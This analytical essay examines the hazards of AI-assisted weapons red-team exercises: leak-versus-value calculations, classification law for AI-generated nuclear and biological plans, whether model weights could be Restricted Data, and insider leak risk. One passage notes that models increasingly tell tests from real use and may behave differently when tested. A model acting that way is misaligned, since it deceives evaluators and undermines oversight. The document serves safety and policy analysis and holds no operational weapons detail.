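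According to Scientific American, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list further and did not test any of the substances. They also left details of the method out of the published paper, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins adds in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details.

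The 40,000 molecules were therefore an ungraded list. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, concludes that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but did not show that the molecules were toxic, since nobody had made them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had enough chemical agents. This is a good reason to think that a state program would gain little from a longer list, but a weaker argument about a list that experts had checked and ranked.

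AI can now help with more of the work than the 2022 model, which only designed molecules. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) describe language models that answer graduate-level science questions and can automate harder tasks when developers build them into agents. They also cite cases in which such models helped people make dangerous compounds. Withholding hazardous data from a model is an incomplete defence. In their tests on harmless data, models could still make predictions about the kind of data the researchers had left out. They propose adding deliberate errors to the sensitive entries to hinder individuals and small groups, but warn that a state might reconstruct the data and build its own model.

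### Who would gain from a leak

No public study measures how much different readers would gain from a red cell's graded plan, so the following is inference. The gain should depend on how much of the plan is new to the reader and how much of it they could use.

A capable state could use nearly all of an exercise's output but would find little new in it, because its own specialists could read the same sources, write similar plans and grade them. It might learn of a correction its specialists had missed, and it would learn what a rival government's experts considered feasible.

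A weaker state might gain the most from such an exercise. It may have money, laboratories and competent scientists, but few people who have worked on weapons. Such a program could follow a good plan, but it lacks the graders' judgement and so could not write or recognise one.

Nearly everything in an exercise would be new to a small group, but the group could use much less of it than a state could. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like organisations could build nuclear weapons. Other weapons are less demanding, and Campbell and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Information can also substitute for something a group lacks, so a plan that removed the need for a scarce specialist would help it more than a plan that assumed the specialist was there.

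The risk also depends on how many people see the plan. Lewis and colleagues reason that easily discovered information is fairly safe to share when the only adversaries are a few sophisticated groups, since they probably know it already. When there are many unsophisticated adversaries, the same information could help some of them past an obstacle they would never have overcome alone. The damage might be small if one capable intelligence service stole the plan and kept it to itself, but the danger would grow if that service shared the plan with an ally or lost it.

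### Deciding whether to run the exercise

Lewis and colleagues recommend judging the hazard before the work starts, since the options are much worse once the information exists. Ekins gives similar advice, and later asked whether the drug-discovery work should have happened at all. A government can put the question as a simple rule. It should run the exercise if

V > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

where V is the value of the better decision that the results make possible, after the cost of the exercise. Each p is the probability of a particular leak and each H is the harm that leak would cause. Only additional harm counts. If a hostile program would have worked out the same plan a year later, H is the harm of its getting there a year early.

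V depends on whether the results could change what officials do. As an invented example, if there is a 10% chance that the results would lead officials to adopt a better policy, and that policy is worth 500 arbitrary units, V is 50. If officials would do the same thing whatever the result, V is zero at best and the exercise is not worth any risk.

| Who obtains the graded plan | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
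|---|---|---|---|
| A capable state | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| A weaker state | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| A small group | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | | | 55 |

The expected harm of 55 is greater than the value of 50, so the government should not run this exercise. The capable state is the most likely thief but accounts for only a small part of the expected harm. If better security halved the chance of a leak to the weaker state, the expected harm would fall to 35 and the exercise would be worth running.

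The harm figures must be averages over the possible outcomes, and an average can be very different from the most likely outcome. The 2,000 for the weaker state could come from a 90% chance of a harm of 200 and a 10% chance of 18,200. An official who used the most likely figure, 200, would get a total of 19 and wrongly approve the exercise. Lewis and colleagues make the more general point that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. This is also the best argument for running some kind of exercise.

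Adding up the harm from each leak is reasonable even if one leak makes another more likely, as long as the harms are separate. If the same state obtained the plan twice, the second copy would add little harm and the sum would be too high.

Nobody can estimate these quantities well. An agency that wants to run the exercise has a reason to choose low probabilities, and it may not count harm to people in other countries, who could suffer much of it. Bostrom notes that a country with a large military lead can make itself less safe through weapons research, because its discoveries eventually reach rivals. The rule is more reliable for comparing two versions of an exercise, since many of the same errors affect both.

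### Creating less hazard

A government can use a benign proxy task, stop before the plan is complete, or have experts grade the parts separately. Each method loses some of the evidence the exercise was meant to provide.

A proxy task removes the most hazard. The plan, the corrections and the verdict all concern something harmless, as in the crop-protection exercise, though the participants still gain practice with the model. The government loses direct evidence about weapons, and the mismatch that Ackerman and colleagues describe could make the proxy overstate or understate the model's ability. Compared with common agents, dangerous ones often have less public information about laboratory work but more about use as weapons, so a model might be worse at the real task in some respects and better in others. Even if scores on the two tasks had a respectable correlation of 0.7, about half of the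 variation in weapons skill (1 − 0.7²) would be unexplained.

Another difficulty, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may recognise an obviously artificial proxy more easily, and might then behave differently. One partial remedy is to give cleared experts a few real steps along with matching proxies and see how closely the scores agree. One version of Ackerman and colleagues' question set could help with this because it leaves the names of agents blank. Organisers can circulate the questions and let a small group fill in the sensitive names.

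Stopping an exercise early limits the corrections and avoids a final verdict. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) recommends similar restraint to people who find a flaw in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It says they should take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because demonstrating the danger may add to the information hazard. Urbina and Ekins showed similar restraint when they left their list unsorted. If the Livermore exercise had stopped with the early design of December 1965, it would have left a less polished plan and a less convincing answer about whether the designers could succeed.

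Ending an exercise early mainly loses evidence about the later stages, where a model might help most or least. The Amazon study shows how misleading a partial result can be. One group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second, while another had the model from the start. For at least one type of weapon, the model had statistically significant effects on both new and revised plans, but in opposite directions. Organisers who had stopped after the first drafts would have missed the effect on revised plans. A state program is likely to have plans already, so that effect may be the one its rivals most need to know about.

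Stopping an exercise early works best when the question is narrow. If officials only want to know whether a model shortens the first stage of a program, the organisers can end the exercise after that stage. They should set the stopping point in advance, because a team that is doing well will want to continue.

When experts grade an exercise in parts, each sees only one step. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, follows a related design. The paper recommends tasks that match single steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. It also says that test designers should minimize information hazards.

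Scores for the separate steps of a plan are hard to combine into a chance that the whole plan succeeds. Suppose a plan has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With the same scores, it could be as high as 80% if the same strengths and weaknesses of the team decide every step, or zero if the steps tend to fail on different occasions or success in one makes another impossible. Only someone who understands how the steps fit together can narrow this range, and that person would need to see much of the plan. The combined document may also be classified even if none of its parts is.

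Dividing the work also makes errors harder to catch. Lewis and colleagues describe how researchers reported a new toxin, said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it, and withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism that produced it, their results contradicted the claim. Similarly, a grader who sees only one step of a plan might accept a faulty assumption that a colleague working on the previous step would have noticed.

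Grading in parts may still be worthwhile. Suppose it reduced the harm of every leak in the invented example by 70%, because a thief would usually get only one graded step. This assumes the organisers divided the writing too, because otherwise the participants would still hold a complete plan. The expected harm would fall from 55 to 16.5. Officials would trust the answer less, so suppose the chance that it would change their policy fell from 10% to 6%. V would then be 30, which is more than the expected harm, so the government should run the exercise. If officials would act only on a verdict about the whole plan, V would be zero and the safer version would not be worth running.

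## How AI-assisted plans are classified

A government that runs a realistic exercise has to decide which results are secret, and in the United States that depends heavily on the type of weapon. A nuclear plan can be secret from the moment someone writes it, even outside the government. A biological or chemical plan is secret only if the government has some claim to it and an official has decided to classify that kind of information.

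### Nuclear plans

The nuclear rule began as a wartime practice. Quist recounts in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that all atomic information in the Manhattan Project was "born classified", and that scientists worked out principles for releasing it only near the end of the war. One early consideration was whether 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could make the same discovery within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Secrecy gains little if a small team could soon find the answer. Uplift studies test a similar question, so an exercise could produce an argument for releasing a secret as well as new secrets to keep.

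Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The 1954 Act added weapon design to the definition, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002). The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

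Information that fits the definition is called "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it or what sources they use.

The Energy Department's procedures, set out in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045, 2018), are less absolute. The department presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of its Office of Classification decides. To classify it, the director must also find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The director considers whether the information is already widely known, whether it would significantly help an adversary develop a weapon, and how the public would benefit from its publication. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify the information.

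The director also starts by presuming that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic science and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified. A red cell's plan could easily contain both kinds of information, beginning like a textbook and later reading more like a design.

Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that people in the United States generate privately, without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that some information is born secret, and the regulations do not clearly settle whether the written decision makes a private design secret or only confirms that it already was. A cautious company would treat a detailed nuclear design as Restricted Data from the start, because a court might apply the definition in the Atomic Energy Act without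 waiting for a written decision.

Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), these procedures, which are in Part 1045, would have lapsed in July 2031 unless the department extended them. The department withdrew that rule on July 9, 2026, after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act's definition would remain, but the requirement for the Secretary's signature could disappear.

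### Biological and chemical plans

The government classifies biological and chemical weapon information as national security information under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which the Energy Department's regulations still cited in July 2026. No statute automatically classifies this information when it is created.

Executive Order 13526 allows information to be classified only if all of its conditions are met. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The subject must be on the order's list, which includes the development of weapons of mass destruction. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 13526*, the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials the President designates have this authority, and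 they must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

A government biologist could therefore write a dangerous plan that was unclassified because no official had considered the subject. Agencies can avoid this by issuing a classification guide in advance that lists which topics are classified and at what level. Staff then use the guide to mark each new document, a process called derivative classification.

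An agency running an exercise should have its guide ready before the first session. Officials made a similar choice in advance for another kind of AI testing when a June 2026 executive order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The two systems also differ in how long secrecy lasts. A guide for national security information specifies how long each item stays classified. Restricted Data stays classified until an authorised person decides to release it. A nuclear plan from an exercise in 2026 could therefore still be secret a century later if nobody had reviewed it.

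### Public facts that are secret together

An AI-assisted plan can be classified even if most of the facts in it are public. The Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways in which combining unclassified nuclear information can make it classified.

Information can become classified through association or compilation. In association, two or more facts combine in a specific way to make a classified statement. In compilation, a large number of often similar items becomes classified because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A red cell does both when it joins scattered facts, chooses among sources and puts the steps in order. The executive order has a similar rule for other subjects, under which a collection can be classified if it reveals a connection that meets the order's standards and that the separate items do not reveal.

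Quist recounts that the scientists who wrote the first declassification rules advised against circulating their whole list of releasable and secret topics, because it gave an overall picture of the Manhattan Project. They recommended giving each reviewer only the part needed for the job. Livermore's classified bibliography of unclassified publications is a later example of a list considered too sensitive to circulate freely.

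The compilation rule could be abused, since every good literature review selects and arranges public facts. The rule covers only collections that add enough value to merit classification, but that standard is vague.

A person trained in classification can classify a compilation of nuclear information if an existing guide covers it. Otherwise, the director of the Office of Classification decides. Organisers of an exercise should therefore ask for guidance on AI-assisted plans before the exercise produces any.

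### A nuclear plan from a company's own test

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its model could help a weapons program. Its own staff, with no government contract, use the model to write a detailed nuclear plan from public sources.

Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary could formally classify this plan, and they could do so at any time. The department would then have to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not give any details and must protect the company's interests as well as national security. It could still be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. If it appeared shortly after a company announced a new model, readers might guess that the model had produced something worth classifying.

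Before any such decision, no formal order would stop the company from keeping the plan. But the plan might already be Restricted Data under the Act, so the company would be wise to stop the test, limit access to the files and ask the department for instructions. It should describe the problem in general terms, because emailing the plan could put classified information on more computers. If the Secretary classified the plan, the company would probably have to surrender or destroy its copies unless it had cleared staff, approved storage and official permission to hold them. It could keep its model and its other records if they did not reveal the same information.

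An agreement with the government could change how a company's plan is classified. Part 1045 defines a contractor broadly enough to include someone who has signed an agreement with the government to perform under a contract, licence or "other agreement". A voluntary testing agreement might qualify, depending on its terms. If it did, the special protection for private information might not apply, and a person trained in classification could mark the plan under an existing guide. A company should settle whether an agreement would make it a contractor before signing.

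### A biological plan made for an agency

If an agency hires the same company to produce a biological weapons plan with the same model, the agency can classify the plan under the executive order because the company is producing it for the government.

An official with classification authority has to decide whether a plan is classified, but can do so through a guide issued before the work begins. The company's staff would then mark the plan as they wrote it. If the agency had no guide, it would need a decision as soon as the work produced anything dangerous, and should protect the papers as if they were classified until then.

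The company could keep whatever the contract and the classification rules allowed. This might include a copy of the plan in an approved facility, but not on its ordinary servers. The contract should also cover the prompts, model outputs and graders' notes, since the company might otherwise treat its logs as business records. The company would still own its model and could use any general conclusions the agency had cleared for release.

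### The same biological plan made privately

If the company writes the same biological plan for its own safety testing, with no government money, request or control, no official can classify it under the executive order. The company can keep the plan and all the transcripts, and secrecy law does not require it to store them in a safe.

If the government learned of the plan, it could write and classify its own assessment. That would probably not make the company's original plan classified. The government could ask the company to destroy the plan or to accept a contract that brought future work under government control. Other laws would still apply, particularly if someone began to carry out the plan.

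The same text can therefore be secret or not depending on who commissioned it. This is awkward because many biological plans would be easier for a small group to use than a nuclear one. A born-secret rule for biology would close the gap, but it would also cover work in medicine, agriculture and public health, whereas nuclear weapon design is a narrower field and much of it began inside government laboratories. As a more limited remedy, the government could commission the most dangerous tests itself, so that the executive order covered the results.

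British law leaves a similar gap. The Official Secrets Act 1989 is aimed mainly at Crown servants and government contractors, so it would offer little control over a biological plan that a private company wrote for itself. Nuclear information is again an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricts anyone from passing on certain information about atomic plant without official consent. Unlike American law, however, the 1946 Act does not make that information classified from the moment it is created.

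### Export controls

Export controls might cover part of what secrecy law leaves out. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad, including some related to biological and chemical weapons. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, although there are exceptions, such as for permanent residents. The company in the last example could therefore need a licence before showing the plan to one of its own foreign engineers.

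These controls generally do not apply to published information, so they would probably not cover a public article repeated by a model. But a new plan that combined and corrected many articles would not itself be published, and it might contain controlled technology even if every source was public.

It is less clear how export controls apply when a foreign customer asks a model a question and receives the answer from an American server. The company supplied the answer but may not have known what it contained, and the customer chose to ask. Export controls also do not stop one American from giving the plan to another, so they supplement classification rather than replace it.

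### Model outputs and weights as Restricted Data

Using a model outside an exercise might also produce Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model which gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. They think there is a high chance of liability under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act also allows the Attorney General to seek a court order against someone who is about to violate it.

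Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

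The argument about outputs is a fairly strong reading of the definition, since using software to help write a detailed weapon design does not exclude it from "all data." The Secretary would still have to consider whether the information was already widely known and sign a determination before formally classifying a private company's output.

The argument about weights is weaker. The regulations define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A model that had memorised a secret document and could reproduce it would seem to qualify. A model that worked out a design from ordinary physics, over hours of calculation with other software, is a harder case. Its weights, like a physics library, might contain no particular secret, even if a skilled user could derive one with their help. If being useful in this way were enough to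 make weights Restricted Data, any sufficiently capable general model could become illegal to publish. Congress could adopt such a rule, but the 1954 definition of Restricted Data is a weak basis for inferring one.

### The Progressive case

Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and put together an explanation from public material. The government conceded that the underlying science was public, but said the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

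Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that stopped publication while the case continued. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster and avoid unproductive approaches. A red cell's plan raises the same concern.

In September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article, so an appeals court never decided whether the government could keep a private person's synthesis of public facts secret. Warren's decision shows that a judge might accept Zhang and Henderson's argument about outputs, but it does not bind other courts.

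The Progressive case helps the government less with model weights. The judge could read Morland's article and hear experts argue about what it revealed, but a court considering a model would have to consider what it might reveal in response to millions of possible questions. The government would have a better case if testers had already obtained a specific secret from the model and could do so repeatedly.

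By the end of the case, the injunction against one publisher was of little use because someone else had published the information. Similarly, Zhang and Henderson point out that a company cannot take back open weights after releasing them.

### Intent and knowledge

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation, or has "reason to believe" that the data will be used for either purpose. The first offence carries a sentence of up to life in prison, and the second carries up to ten years.

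Zhang and Henderson think the second requirement might be easy to meet. In their reading, Warren largely inferred the magazine's reason to believe from the danger of the article. They add that AI companies have publicly predicted nuclear risks from their own models, citing a warning Anthropic published in October 2024.

This inference seems hasty. The statute refers to a belief that particular data *will* be used to cause harm or to help a foreign nation, and a general prediction that future models could be dangerous is weak evidence of such a belief. The magazine also knew what was in its article and why the government objected to it, while a company may never have read what its model told a customer.

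If a red cell told a company that its model reliably produced a workable design, and the company released the weights anyway, a prosecutor would have a much stronger argument about what the company had reason to believe. The company could still argue in its defence that it did not expect anyone to use the design. Even so, some companies might conclude that it was safer not to test. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government set clear thresholds and explain how developers should evaluate their models. They note that informal conversations may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller companies. Such guidance would be more useful if it also protected companies that reported a problem promptly.

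Government employees and contractors face a stricter rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, they commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data, even if they don't expect anyone to use it for harm. The rule would apply to many of the people in a government exercise, and could apply to a company that tested its model under a government contract.

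### The Princeton student

Zhang and Henderson also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using public information. They write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. In most popular accounts, the FBI took the paper, which it could have done without any official deciding that the contents were Restricted Data. The story is therefore uncertain evidence of how the government applied the born-secret rule to private work.

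It is also weak evidence about how easy weapons are to design, since nobody built or tested the device. Zhang and Henderson suggest that AI models become more likely to cross the Act's threshold as they approach the ability of a physics undergraduate. Models have already passed that level on many tests, but answering physics questions well does not show that a model can design a weapon. Livermore's designers had doctorates and needed three person-years. Testing the model directly would provide better evidence than comparing it with Phillips.

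### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control private information, even when that information is dangerous. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a proposal to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning an order that stops speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

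A complete weapon plan would meet that test more easily than most AI research, but the harm might not count as "immediate" because a state might need years to carry out the plan. The government could reply that the loss of the secret would be immediate and irreversible, even if the weapon came later. Warren accepted the government's case in 1979, but a modern court might not, especially if similar information was already public.

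Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects an AI system's algorithms and the text people use it to create, but probably not its weights. They stress that the law is unsettled. One of the main cases, about an encryption program called Snuffle, left no binding precedent.

If they are right, Zhang and Henderson's argument has a different weakness for outputs than for weights. Outputs fit the definition of Restricted Data well but have more protection as speech than weights, which fit the definition poorly. A new law on the release of dangerous weights might therefore survive a court challenge more easily than a broad attempt to apply the 1954 Act. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably allow a system requiring companies to get approval before releasing models, but that Congress would have to authorise it.

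These objections are much weaker for a government exercise, because the government commissioned the work and participants with clearances have agreed to protect what they learn. The free-speech problem arises mainly when a company produces a similar plan on its own.

### Marking thousands of pages

A reviewer has to apply these rules to the transcripts. Suppose 20 participants in a nuclear exercise each produce 150 pages, or 3,000 in total. At three minutes per page, the review takes 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. If 60 of the pages contain secrets and the reviewer catches 95% of them, they will miss three. AI agents that work for hours without supervision could produce far more text than this.

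The classification system developed when there was less material to review. In 1947, according to Quist, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed around 1,200 documents and recommended declassifying more than 1,000. Reviewers now need training and can classify only in subjects they know, so a plan that covered several fields might need several reviewers.

Part 1045 lets the organisers of an exercise postpone most of the classification work by treating unreviewed transcripts as working papers. They must date the papers, mark every page with the highest classification the contents might require, and protect them at that level. A classifier must review the papers before they leave the group that produced them, before anyone files them permanently, or once the group has kept them for more than 180 days without changing them.

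If no guide covers the material, the question goes to the Office of Classification. The office has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report a new decision. Until the office decides, the organisers must protect the papers as at least Secret Restricted Data.

Software could sort the pages and flag likely secrets, but a trained person would still have to take responsibility for the classification. The front page of a finished nuclear document must identify the classifier and the guidance used. A sorting model would also need access to classification guides, which are restricted to people with a need to know, so it would have to run on a suitably protected system.

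The organisers could reasonably mark everything at the highest level as a temporary precaution, but leaving it there would make useful findings hard to share. The regulations forbid officials to use an improper level to restrict who sees a document. They also forbid classifying information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, so an agency could not keep a result secret merely because the exercise had gone badly.

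Marking the classification of each paragraph makes it easier to extract the unclassified parts later. Agencies can choose whether to do this for Restricted Data, but normally have to do it for national security information. The rules do not allow it for a nuclear document classified by compilation, because the combination of its contents reveals the secret. Deleting a few technical paragraphs from an exercise transcript classified this way might still leave a revealing selection of topics.

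For most readers outside the exercise, a short new report would be better than redacted transcripts. Part 1045 recommends putting nuclear secrets in a separate classified addendum when officials want to publish as much as possible or make a document easier to handle. The main report would still need an official review before publication, but the reviewer would check a few pages instead of 3,000.

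## Leakage through participants, graders and readers

Even if a government locks up or destroys an exercise's transcripts, the people who wrote and read them will still remember a good deal. They will forget most of the figures and long procedures, but some of the most useful findings, such as which approach worked or which step the experts found hardest, are short enough to remember for life.

### What each group learns

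Participants know their own team's plan best, and the model can also teach them things outside their specialty. In an ordinary weapons laboratory, a chemist with an engineering question would have to ask an engineer, who could refuse to answer unless the chemist had a good reason to ask. A model with its safeguards off would probably just answer, in terms the chemist could follow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that AI could help pass on tacit knowledge in this way. Its trial, which gave some beginners a chatbot and others only the internet, was too small to give statistically significant results, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, a participant could leave with knowledge of several fields when officials had approved access to only one.

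Participants also learn how to get good work out of a model and where it tends to make mistakes. They can use that skill with other models, and it would be hard to define in a classification guide.

Graders see more plans than any participant does and know what is wrong with them, so they are less likely than participants to leave believing in a plan that would have failed. Organisers who lack expertise may be tempted to add graders, as federal auditors did in 2026 when they showed chatbots' answers to outside experts.

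Support staff such as computer administrators, security officers and note-takers may understand little of the science, but they can often open every team's files. *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026) describes the case of Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. Laatsch copied secrets from a workstation onto notebook paper and sometimes hid the notes in his socks and lunchbox, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. Software that monitors downloads would not detect someone copying by hand. Laatsch failed because the supposed foreign official who answered his email was an FBI agent.

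Readers of the report usually learn the least, but there can be many of them, as there were at Livermore, and their number keeps growing. They are also the most likely to be involved in a policy dispute that a striking result could settle, which gives some of them a reason to leak it.

### How the knowledge gets out

Some people disclose secrets on purpose. AFP's *Wife of US nuclear engineer pleads guilty in sub secrets plot* (2022) reports that Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, planned to sell submarine secrets to a foreign buyer, and that his wife admitted taking part. Like a red cell's participants, Toebbe had the training to know what a buyer would value. Money is not the only motive, since Laatsch wanted to become a citizen of the country he approached. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information*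 (2026) describes a CIA contractor accused of passing secrets to a romantic partner who published leaks online.

Leaks through carelessness may be more common than malicious ones. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, quote an American security expert who considers careless or complacent staff a greater threat than malicious ones. They also mention John Deutch, a CIA director who handled highly sensitive information on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Members of a red cell that works from public sources can easily leak its secret findings by accident, because those findings resemble everything else they know. A biologist answering a question at a conference might start with a fact from an old paper and, without noticing, add a connection the exercise had found.

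Foreign intelligence services also recruit people who have no plan to betray anyone. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026) counted at least five American cases in 2025 in which prosecutors accused current or former government personnel of passing information to foreign services. Nearly all began with online contact. Only one or two cases had become public in each of the previous three years, though the increase may only reflect more active prosecution. A researcher found more than 100 websites linked to a network of fake firms, but could not tell how well they worked. Recruiters often start by offering too much money for harmless work, such as $1,000 for a two-page paper, and then ask more sensitive questions. Former red cell members would be obvious targets, and a false offer might look ordinary to them because there is a real market for consultants who test AI models.

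The last route involves no wrongdoing. Participants return to their careers and draw on what they know, as Selden did after the Livermore experiment. Someone who learned in an exercise that a method was promising might choose a related research project years later and publish it in good faith, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. A reviewer can remove sentences from the manuscript but cannot easily tell whether the exercise influenced the author's choice of subject.

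### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that n people know a secret and each has the same probability p of leaking it. If they behave independently, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret had a 0.1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), a secret known to 12 people would have about a 1.2% chance of leaking. Livermore made 109 copies of its 1969 report, so the chance would be about 10.3% if each copy had one reader and about 28% if each had three.

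The chance of a leak depends as much on how long a secret must be kept as on how many people know it. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, 12 people would have about a 30% chance of at least one leak over 30 years. Nuclear secrets can stay classified for longer than that.

The independence assumption fails because everyone in the group passes the same background checks and works for the same managers, and a recruiter who finds one of them may ask for the names of others. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the vetting was good, making p 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it was poor, making p 0.55%. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of a leak among 109 people falls slightly, to about 9.3%. But if the vetting was poor, the chance is about 45%, and the organisers would not know which case they were in.

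The size of the group can also change p. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) is about guards at nuclear sites, but much of its argument applies here. Pressure to hire quickly can lead to weaker background checks, so each new person may be a greater risk than the last. If expanding a group to 109 people doubled p to 0.2%, the chance of a leak would be almost 20%. But a larger group can require that nobody handle the most sensitive material alone, which may be impractical with a very small staff.

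The formula also counts every leak equally. A grader who reveals the corrections to eight plans does far more harm than an official who reveals one line of a summary, so organisers should calculate the risk separately for each group.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters are the main case of an insider attack from a defensive program. In September and October 2001, someone posted envelopes containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, sent the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

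Investigators linked the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained, and ruled out everyone else with access to it. Ivins had also spent unexplained late nights alone in the laboratory just before the mailings. For a motive, investigators pointed to the vaccine program, which was failing before the attacks and recovered afterward.

The scientific evidence is weaker than the Justice Department suggested. The FBI asked the National Academies to examine it, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from the flask but did not prove it, and that science alone could not settle their origin. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how skilled the sender had to be, although the Justice Department had treated Ivins's rare skill as evidence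 of guilt. The review committee did not examine the rest of the criminal evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. Bunn and Sagan still think the best available evidence points to him.

Ivins's employers had missed several warnings. According to CBS News' *Panel*, a court-ordered panel reported in 2011 that Ivins had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist about a year before the institute hired him in 1980. He named her on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. With the benefit of hindsight, the panel believed that this history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance and kept him away from anthrax. The Army's later checks were also unimpressive. An Army spokesperson told CBS News that the military granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, almost three years after the letters, and did not require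 periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

If the FBI is right, Ivins was neither a foreign agent nor a terrorist sympathiser. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not mean to kill anyone and wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax. A loyalty check would therefore have missed him. A red cell also employs people whose funding and standing depend on officials taking a threat seriously, so one of them might be tempted to leak an alarming result.

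The comparison with a red cell has limits. The sender used living spores, but a red cell produces only information, so a leak from it would be harder to investigate. The FBI could narrow its list of suspects because few people had access to one flask. If a foreign program obtained a plan based on public sources, the government that wrote it might never find out, let alone identify who had leaked it.

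The case also shows that exercises can bring suspicion on innocent people. The FBI investigated Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute, partly because he seemed to know how an attack by post would work. The Justice Department later noted that biodefence specialists commonly wrote such scenarios for training. It cleared Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. After a real attack, a former red cell member might also struggle to explain what they knew, particularly if the records of the exercise were secret.

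### Vetting and its effect on the result

*Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) says that better vetting might have stopped Ivins and that the panel recommended several changes to the screening of people who work with dangerous agents. But Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that background checks solve the problem. Aldrich Ames, who spied on the CIA while working there, passed lie detector tests. Other people become a danger only after years in the job, or because someone threatens their family.

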